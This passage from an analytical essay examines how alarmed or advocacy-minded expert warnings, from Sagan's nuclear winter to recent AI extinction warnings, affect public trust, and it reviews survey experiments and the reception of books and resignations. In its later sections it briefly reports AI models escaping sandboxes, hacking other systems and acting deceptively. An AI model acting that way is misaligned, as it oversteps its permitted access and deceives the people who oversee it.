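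The Kuwait error gave people with no stake in nuclear strategy a reason to doubt Sagan. But the fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, because they produced less than 1 per cent of the smoke expected from a full-scale war. The *Dallas Morning News* reported that the theory might still be correct, though its headline mentioned only that doomsday had not come. The experiments on retracted certainty suggest that Sagan would have lost less credibility if he had given a range on television. Zimmer worried that people might now also ignore scientists who warned about global warming.

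Nobody seems to have polled the same people about Sagan before and after any of these events, so the relative size of the three effects is a matter of judgement. The politics and the publicity are also hard to separate, because both came from the same television appearances.

### The pledge against missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures from scientists who promised to refuse its money. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, signatories called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and aimed to turn the public and Congress against it. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments,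 according to Physics Today. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that signatories at Princeton hoped to show that the scientific community did not support the programme.

Some scientists who disliked missile defence also disliked the SDI boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concerns about the programme but urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research.

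Frank Press, who was president of the National Academy of Sciences at the time, is the source of the claim that such campaigns deprived the country of independent advice. In 2006 Pielke asked him why the Academy had never studied missile defence. Press replied that about 60 per cent of its members had signed a petition against it, so politicians would have dismissed any Academy report, however balanced the committee. Pielke doesn't say which petition Press meant. It may have been the pledge, or a separate appeal such as the one reported in the Los Angeles Times article *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985), whose signatories included 54 Nobel laureates.

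If 60 per cent of members had signed, a randomly chosen committee of twelve would have had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of containing no signatory. Press could have chosen only people who hadn't signed, but then opponents of the programme would have accused him of stacking the committee.

Even so, independent advice did not disappear. Although huge numbers of physicists had signed the pledge, their professional body, the American Physical Society, published a detailed technical study of laser and particle-beam weapons in 1987. It concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research to learn whether such weapons could work. The Academy may have lost a chance to advise, but Press was explaining a decision some twenty years later, and he may have had other reasons to avoid a fight with the White House.

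### Reassurance after Fukushima

Japanese experts lost trust by playing down danger, almost the opposite of what Sagan did. After an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Haruki Madarame, who chaired Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, told the prime minister that a hydrogen explosion would not happen. One tore apart a reactor building the same day. Shunichi Yamashita, a radiation specialist advising the local government, told residents that radiation did not affect people who smiled. He later said he had been trying to help them relax. The president of the Meteorological Society of Japan asked members not to publish their own forecasts of where the radioactive material would drift, for fear of confusing the public.

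Critics called such experts *goyō gakusha*, roughly "scholars in the service of the authorities". The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported in 2012 that 24 of the safety commission's 89 members had accepted donations from the nuclear industry. In surveys reported in the Japanese government's science white paper that year, the share of people who trusted scientists fell by roughly ten percentage points, from around 80 per cent.

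Much of the reassurance about health has held up. In 2021 the United Nations committee on radiation reported no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident. Yamashita's general message was more accurate than many of the frightening ones, yet he became a symbol of untrustworthy expertise. Residents had reason to suspect reporting bias, since other experts were holding back forecasts. Like the BPA experiment described earlier, the case suggests that calm speakers can seem as partisan as alarmed ones when they appear close to an industry. But people had also just watched a plant fail that experts had called safe, and experts would have lost some trust for that reason whatever tone they took.

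### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known warning about nuclear war is the Doomsday Clock, a drawing that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947. Veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded the magazine in 1945. Its experts move the clock's hands towards midnight when they think the world is closer to catastrophe. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight because the artist thought that position looked good. The experts set it at 17 minutes in 1991 and at 85 seconds, the closest ever, in January 2026.

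The Doomsday Clock reliably gets into the news each January. Very little else is known about its effect. A survey experiment could easily test it, but none seems to have been published. The historical record can't settle the question, because the *Bulletin* sets the hands in response to events. It moved them back in 1991 after the superpowers signed an arms treaty, so the clock's position would closely match the state of arms control even if no politician had ever looked at it.

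The Doomsday Clock also can't be proven wrong the way Sagan was in 1991, because nobody can test a setting of 85 seconds to midnight. For the same reason, the people who set it can't earn the credit a forecaster gets for being right, and people who have seen the hands near midnight all their lives may reasonably stop paying attention.

### When false alarms stop people responding

Many critics of alarmed experts, including those who say that AI researchers are crying wolf, assume that each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory and described the results in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, then cancelled it. When he warned them again, their bodies showed weaker signs of fear. But the volunteers could only wait for the shock, so the experiments couldn't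 show whether false alarms would have made them less likely to protect themselves.

Tornado warnings are a better test, since about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed 12 to 29 per cent more people in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) likewise found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, even though residents had a poor idea of their county's rate.

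JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) found no such pattern among 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found something similar when they studied residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricane threats in the summer of 1996. They concluded that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether residents left the second time.

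People who ignore a warning because most warnings are false may be making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose leaving home for a night costs a family $500 and staying through a flood costs them $50,000. Leaving is worth it if more than one warning in a hundred is correct, so the family can sensibly leave even if they think the dam engineer who issues the warnings is usually wrong. If leaving cost $20,000, more than two warnings in five would have to be correct.

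How the forecaster explains a warning also matters. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide whether to salt roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Many false alarms reduced trust in the advice, but reducing their number modestly made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing helped more, which fits the vaccine experiments on ranges. The hurricane residents could see for themselves that the first storm had been real and had gone elsewhere.

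Repeated false alarms seem most harmful when the source gives a flat yes or no, the response is expensive, and nobody explains what happened. These conclusions come from small and partly conflicting studies, and they don't apply neatly to Sagan's warnings. A tornado forecaster issues many warnings, so people can judge the forecaster's record. Nobody has a record of predicting the effects of nuclear war between superpowers, so people tend to judge those warnings by predictions about other events, as critics did when they used the Kuwait fires to argue against nuclear winter.

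### Reading history backwards

Cases like these have no comparison group. To measure how much publicity hurt Sagan's credibility, we would need to know how his warning would have been received if he had published in *Science* but stayed off television. The closest comparison is the 1982 paper by Crutzen and Birks, which led to a congressional hearing without a similar publicity campaign. But that paper made no claim about freezing temperatures, so publicity was not the only difference.

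Writers also choose cases for their outcomes. A defender of advocacy would skip Sagan and cite Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, the chemists who warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. Rowland campaigned for a ban while the industry attacked him. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the two men shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Crutzen. Neither this case nor Sagan's proves whether advocacy is safe or ruinous. Writers rarely mention scientists who campaigned, were mildly wrong and suffered no consequences, though there may be hundreds of them.

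Successful warnings can also look like false alarms. The ozone layer did not collapse, and someone who knew nothing about the Montreal Protocol might conclude that the chemists had exaggerated. In this case, scientists can answer that charge because they have kept measuring ozone-depleting gases. A model published in 2009 suggests that without controls on these gases, about two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

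The millennium bug is harder to judge. Engineers warned in the 1990s that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some countries that had done much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted, although those countries were using software that others had already fixed.

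## Experiments on AI-risk messages

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on warnings about AI than on warnings about climate change. Many of the AI experiments concern existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Most measure whether a message makes people worry, and hardly any measure what people think of whoever wrote it.

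### Fear, hope and a mixture

In 2023 a master's student at Oxford came closest to testing tone directly, by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article concentrated on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

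Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Readers of the fear article were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1, and the share choosing 7 rose from 2 to 9 per cent. If the groups were the same size, that is about 27 people out of 300 instead of 6. Chance would not normally produce so large a difference, but 27 people are still a small minority.

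Readers also found the fear article less credible. The student's analysis suggests that readers' fear raised their estimate of the risk, and that the article's lower credibility offset only part of the increase.

One reason to be careful with this result is that readers rated the article, not its author. Each condition also used only one article, so a single clumsy sentence could explain the gap in credibility. The hope article contained different facts, because it described work on reducing the risks. People who already worried about AI may have reported both more fear and more risk, whichever article they read. The student also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely.

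The student asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's. Readers of the hope article were the most supportive, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Support seemed to depend more on whether people thought regulation would work than on how frightened they were, which is roughly what Witte's theory of fear and efficacy predicts.

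The fear article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more hopeful supported a pause less, which makes sense because people who have just read that researchers are making progress have less reason to want them to stop. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more likely to say that they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. On this evidence, sounding hopeful would probably weaken a campaign for a pause, but it has no obvious disadvantage in a campaign for a regulator.

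Frightening texts can also reduce confidence in remedies. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. It was about 147,000 to 1 for AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for testing.

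The result for testing is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after people read the packet, always in the same order. But if it holds, a scientist who wants governments to test AI systems could undermine her proposal by describing the danger as unstoppable. More surprisingly, the researchers could not tell from the data whether the packet had changed people's fear of humans losing control of AI.

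Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. They gave another 718 people neutral texts about AI, half of them in language that made the systems sound human ("how they think") and half in plainer terms ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to people's views. They conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That fits their data, but describing a machine as if it thinks is a much subtler change to a text than adding a description of a catastrophe.

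### Victims and statistics

The "wall of black water" in the dam engineer's letter is alarming partly because readers can picture it. An honours student and her colleagues tested how this kind of vividness affects concern about AI in 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote short stories about four dangers: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave the scale of the problem in statistics. They measured each person's concern before and after reading a story.

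Every story raised concern, and the stories about individual victims raised it more, apparently because people found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only one set in an imagined future, while the others resembled news reports.

This result should make experts uneasy as well as hopeful. Nobody has yet died in an AI takeover, so anyone who wants to describe a victim has to invent one. The invention might not reduce readers' trust in the writer while they are absorbed in the story, but it might reduce that trust a good deal once a critic points out that none of it happened. The team measured readers' concern just after they read the story and did not ask about trust in the writer, so the experiment can't show whether readers moved by the story would later feel manipulated by it.

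### Extinction or everyday harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from what AI does now, such as reproducing social biases or spreading misinformation. This objection has little to do with tone. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants saw five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

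The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 that could easily be due to chance. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

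This is good evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed supply of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it leaves open whether extinction warnings draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. That could happen even if readers worry about both, because a minister with one bill to pass has to choose between subjects.

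A message can also change what people believe without leading them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. The team, who work in campaigning and communications, wrote three messages on each of six themes. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people four messages in each of fifteen rounds and asked them to pick the best and the worst.

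| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Strongest on average |
| Children | Also strong, with the most consistent scores |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, but stronger among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst, though it did best with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst, mainly because of one message |
| Existential risk | Weakest on average |

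Existential risk ranked last or second to last with most groups. Its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, and suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this with AI.

Their conclusion goes too far, because the method can only rank messages against one another. Even if all 18 messages had made people more willing to act, one of them would still have finished last. The Oxford experiment did have a control group, and even its article that dealt only with catastrophe raised support for regulation. Taken together, the two studies most likely mean that extinction warnings have some effect and that warnings about jobs and children have a larger one.

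The ranking may also overstate how well the jobs theme works. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A single message about an AI therapist that left a user unsure what was real lowered the mental health theme's score. Without that message, people would have picked the theme as best and as worst about equally often.

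### When an expert's number lowers the estimate

In 2024, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran a small poll with odd results, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. One of the eleven was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

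The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. About 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them, and the rest did not change them. The argument from expert opinion did worst, though people who warn about AI often use it.

One possible explanation, suggested by a reader of the results, is that the argument cited experts as giving extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", when the median respondent had already said 11 per cent and the average was 24 per cent. Someone who started at 20 per cent and gave the experts' figure equal weight would end at 12.5 per cent. She would look unpersuaded in a survey that measured only belief in the danger, although she had trusted the experts enough to change her estimate. A fall in concern after a warning therefore doesn't always mean that the speaker has lost credibility.

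The poll also gives a reason to distrust ratings of how convincing a text is. People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, though it gave no reason to expect a catastrophe. About 45 people read each argument, so the ranking may be mostly noise. But if ratings are this unreliable, small differences in the credibility ratings of the Oxford articles may not mean much.

An earlier version of the poll printed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people who took it, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The sample is very small, but someone publishes a counterargument to most warnings about AI within hours, and almost none of the experiments include one.

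Other surveys found larger changes with weaker methods. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch people one of several news articles or videos, including a clip titled as Elon Musk's last warning. According to its *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had more effect than articles. In the pilot study *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they had become more concerned and 80 per cent more supportive of federal regulation.

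Neither of these surveys had a comparison group that saw something else. Anyone who gives an estimate, watches a film about extinction and then answers the same question again can guess what result the researchers hope for. Asking people directly whether a text made them more concerned encourages them even more to say yes.

### A talk at Harvard

The most forceful AI warning tested in a survey of this kind is the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title is both certain and alarming. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. He spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed, so Soares was measuring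 the effect of his own talk.

He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI systems trained on human writing might understand human goals better than earlier AI did. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

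Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of these, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table shows how the change varied with how much people had already heard about the arguments.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
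| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

One more person had heard nothing beforehand. The drop in the experts' estimates comes from two people and could easily be chance, but none of the ten raised their estimate. People who know a subject well have usually heard the arguments before, so a talk gives them less reason to change their estimates. The groups' estimates were about the same before the event, but afterwards the people who had known least tended to give the highest ones.

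That pattern fits equally well with newcomers learning something important and with newcomers adopting the view of whoever spoke to them last. Their confidence in their estimates also rose the most. Surveying the audience again a month later, or having the same audience hear a good speaker on the other side, would help distinguish the two explanations.

People who disliked the title probably didn't attend. Before Soares spoke, the audience's average estimate was about three times the 16.2 per cent average among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask people to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Forty people answered the survey before the talk but not the one after it. If all of them had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, they would have had to lower their estimates by about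 14 points each, which seems unlikely because most people who answered both surveys didn't change theirs.

The survey is decent evidence that an alarming and very certain message can further persuade people who are already interested, even when a moderator challenges it. It is not evidence about the general public, including their reaction to the book. Kestin and Soares also did not ask whether people trusted Soares. Some of those who moved up may have trusted him, while others may have disliked him but found his argument hard to answer.

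### Who gives the warning

Few experiments vary the person who warns about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did so with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, but their messages were about AI's energy use, not the danger of losing control of AI. Some people read that AI saves energy and others that it consumes huge amounts. Half of each group got the message from a scientist and half from a journalist.

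What the text said affected people's views far more than who it came from. On a scale from -100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. Of many outcomes, the source detectably affected only people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups were ultimately relying on scientists. Comparing a scientist with, say, an AI company's chief executive might have given a different result.

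Focus groups in the summer of 2026 hint that sounding like an advocate would make expert warnings less credible. Engagious, a research firm, played messages to conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first-round script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

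People who warn against their own interests normally gain trust, so in theory these warnings should have been unusually credible. The conservatives may not have seen them as warnings against the speakers' interests. A company head who says his product could end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful, and a sceptical listener could take that for advertising. The groups may also have disliked the three men.

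For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that a danger they had considered speculative now seemed real.

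This was not an experiment, because nobody randomly assigned people to the two scripts. Engagious also changed other lines, including one that now admitted how much the danger sounded like science fiction. The finding is still plausible and useful. An expert who describes something that has already happened doesn't have to ask her audience to trust her forecast. The dam engineer, for example, could show a photograph of the corroded gates.

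The groups also supported specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general. An expert who wants such measures may therefore not need to convince people of the risk of catastrophe.

### Who measured trust

The studies above provide little evidence for or against the common claim that alarm or advocacy makes people trust an expert less. The table lists the measure from each study that comes closest to trust.

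| Study | Closest measure of trust |
|---|---|
| Oxford dissertation | Credibility of the article |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Trust in kinds of media (people trusted mainstream outlets more than YouTube channels) |
| AI Impacts | How compelling the argument was |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Trust in scientists, news and social media, used only to adjust the other results |
| Hoes and Gilardi; Hou and colleagues; Trippenbach and colleagues; Kestin and Soares; the study of victims and statistics | None |

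Even the Oxford student did not ask the questions about competence, honesty and goodwill that Kotcher and others asked readers of climate posts. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, a pair of German experiments, compared texts about AI's risks with texts about its progress, but the researchers wanted to know how people judge AI itself as a source of scientific information.

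A Chinese experiment comes closest to a proper test. In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang (not the Zhang who studied *Nature*'s endorsement) showed 635 adults a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, that warned of a risk from AI. The warning came from scientists, the government, an AI company, the traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). People rated how credible the information was, and rated their trust in science before and after reading it. Unlike the American studies, this design can show whether a warning damages trust in the whole field.

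Zhang has published the data and design but not the findings. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could easily miss a credibility gap smaller than about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and Dr. Wilson's loss of credibility over flu shots was smaller than that. Zhang varied who gave the warning and whether the risk was visible, but not how frightened or certain the speaker sounded.

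## How the main AI warnings and books were received, 2023 to 2026

Real warnings about AI come from people whose employers and opinions are known, and critics respond within hours. Four of the best-known warnings since 2023 differ enough in tone to compare roughly.

| Warning | Policy advice | Political side-taking | Certainty | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Very general: make the risk a global priority | None | Low: a "risk", with no number | Grave subject, flat wording |
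| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Drastic: a worldwide halt | None | Almost total | High |
| International AI Safety Report (2025 and 2026) | None | None | Low: it sets out where experts disagree | Low |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation posts (September 2026) | Limited: companies should not decide alone | None, though he condemns two companies | High about the companies, lower about extinction | High |

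None of the four endorsed a party or candidate, so their reception provides no test of political side-taking.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the shortest of these warnings in May 2023. More than 350 people initially signed the 22-word statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

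The statement contained no forecast or emotional language, so critics attacked its priorities and the signatories' motives. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied almost at once in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it. In June, *Nature*'s editors complained that talk of a future doomsday drew attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi later tested this objection on individual readers and did not confirm it. In *The Atlantic*, Matteo Wong called the talk of doom a decoy.

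So flat wording did not protect the signatories from suspicion about their motives. It may even have drawn attention to those motives, because readers of a sentence without arguments can judge only who signed it, and some of the signatories were selling AI.

### A book with no doubt in its title

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international treaty to stop this work, and would accept military strikes on data centres that violate it.

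Some reviewers disliked the book's manner. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared reading it to being shut in a room with irritating students. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, complained mainly that the book made no scientific case for its claims, and his title, *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*, implied that the pair were helping the companies they oppose. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the book readable but its argument fatally flawed, and thought people should worry about problems such as climate change instead. David Shariatmadari was kinder in the Guardian, praising the book's clarity but finding its conclusions hard to accept.

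Reviewers who already worried about AI had different objections. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the arguments were too weak to support near-certainty. Clara Collier, in Asterisk magazine, pointed out that the case depends on AI improving itself very suddenly, which the book does little to defend. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed with much of the book but thought the fictional account of an AI takeover was needlessly dramatic.

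These readers should be the easiest to persuade, and the book lost some of their support because of its certainty. A more cautious book might have kept that support and attracted much less notice. But reviewers are a small and unusual audience. The survey of Soares's Harvard talk did not measure whether listeners trusted him, and nobody seems to have asked the wider public whether the book changed their trust in its writers or in AI researchers.

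### A report without recommendations

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the climate panel's assessments. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers review the evidence and by design recommend no policies.

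The first edition reports that some experts think people losing control of AI is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act before the evidence is strong may impose useless rules, while those that wait may act too late. The report therefore already acknowledged the most damaging objection a critic could have raised, that the evidence was thin.

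The report was ridiculed much less than the book, but its calm tone didn't lead to action. About two weeks after the first edition came out, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. It would be unfair to blame the report's tone, since his government would probably have ignored a frightening report too.

### A resignation and two confirmations

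Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they kept going because they believed no rival would be as careful.

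Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, distinguishes Coxon's criticism from the cruder claim that the companies' safety work is fake. Coxon called that work inadequate given the pressure on it, and argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

Two people still at Anthropic then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger leads its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

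Those replies helped Coxon in a way that tone could not. His most confident claim was that his colleagues who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity within this decade. They could confirm or deny that they believed this, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction. Two confirmations don't show what the whole industry believes, but they are stronger evidence alongside a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

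A warning can also alarm people without being certain. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 per cent" leaves open a chance of almost 90 per cent that what he fears will not happen, but it still shocked people. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

Critics mostly questioned Coxon's standing and the industry's motives. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had started such a panic with claims that were years old. Michael Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a similar comparison with the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing more powerful systems.

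The 2023 letter sounded about as alarmed as Coxon's posts and had far more famous signatories, yet his posts seem to have caused a bigger stir, so a more alarmed tone was probably not the reason. Ball wonders whether the posts were the final straw after years of growing unease. By September 2026 AI models had also broken out of test environments and hacked real companies, so Coxon was warning people who had recently read about something similar.

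### How boldly to speak

Before his book came out, Soares urged people who fear an AI catastrophe to say so plainly and often in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He included people who work in policy and worry about seeming strange. He reported that conversations with officials went better when he treated the danger as a serious and sensible topic than when people seemed embarrassed to raise it.

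Soares's argument is plausible. Listeners who can't judge the evidence look at how the speaker behaves, and a speaker who apologises for a claim invites them to dismiss it. If a scientist thinks AI might kill everyone but talks only about deepfakes, listeners may also feel misled when they learn what she fears. But his evidence is mostly his own experience, and officials who agree to meet him are not a random sample of listeners. His advice also doesn't require certainty, though it is easy to misread that way. Someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction can follow it by saying "10 per cent" without embarrassment, as Hubinger did.

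Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disagrees with Soares mainly about what the evidence supports. But he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and asked the US Senate to regulate AI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he argued that widely used, unreliable AI was already dangerous, whether or not superintelligence was close. He has also written that literal extinction is very unlikely, because people are numerous, resourceful and spread across the planet. If he is right, a book called *Everyone Dies* claims far more than anyone knows, even if it is courageous.

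This part of the dispute is only partly about tone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain, a more tentative title would have misrepresented their view, so Marcus's objection has to be that they shouldn't be so sure. An outsider can still reasonably worry that opponents could use one overconfident warning to discredit other experts, as they did after Sagan's forecast about Kuwait.

Ball's criticism goes further than Marcus's. He thinks the argument about numbers misses the point, because the AI industry has taught the public to see its products as the work of geniuses and to defer to them. He complains that news coverage assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

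Ball is right that building a system and forecasting its effect on civilisation are different skills. Coxon worked on training models, and no qualification exists in predicting extinction. Journalists should have asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure. But Ball also says the industry has imposed the extinction story, and his own examples count against that. He mentions the warnings of Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and the 2014 book *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, neither of whom was selling AI. The source of a claim is a reason to examine it more closely, but Ball would need another argument to show that the extinction claim is false.

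### Whether the warnings are sales talk

The suspicion that companies warn about AI in order to sell it is a separate issue, because it concerns motive and would apply to a calm warning as much as a frantic one. It is also a charge of reporting bias. If a company would say its product might end the world whether or not it believed so, the statement is no evidence of danger.

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the charge that AI warnings serve as marketing. He argues that investors have put enormous sums into AI and will get their money back only if people adopt it everywhere. A warning of extinction also advertises AI, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must surely be able to handle everyday tasks. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation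 that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as marketing, "intentional or not".

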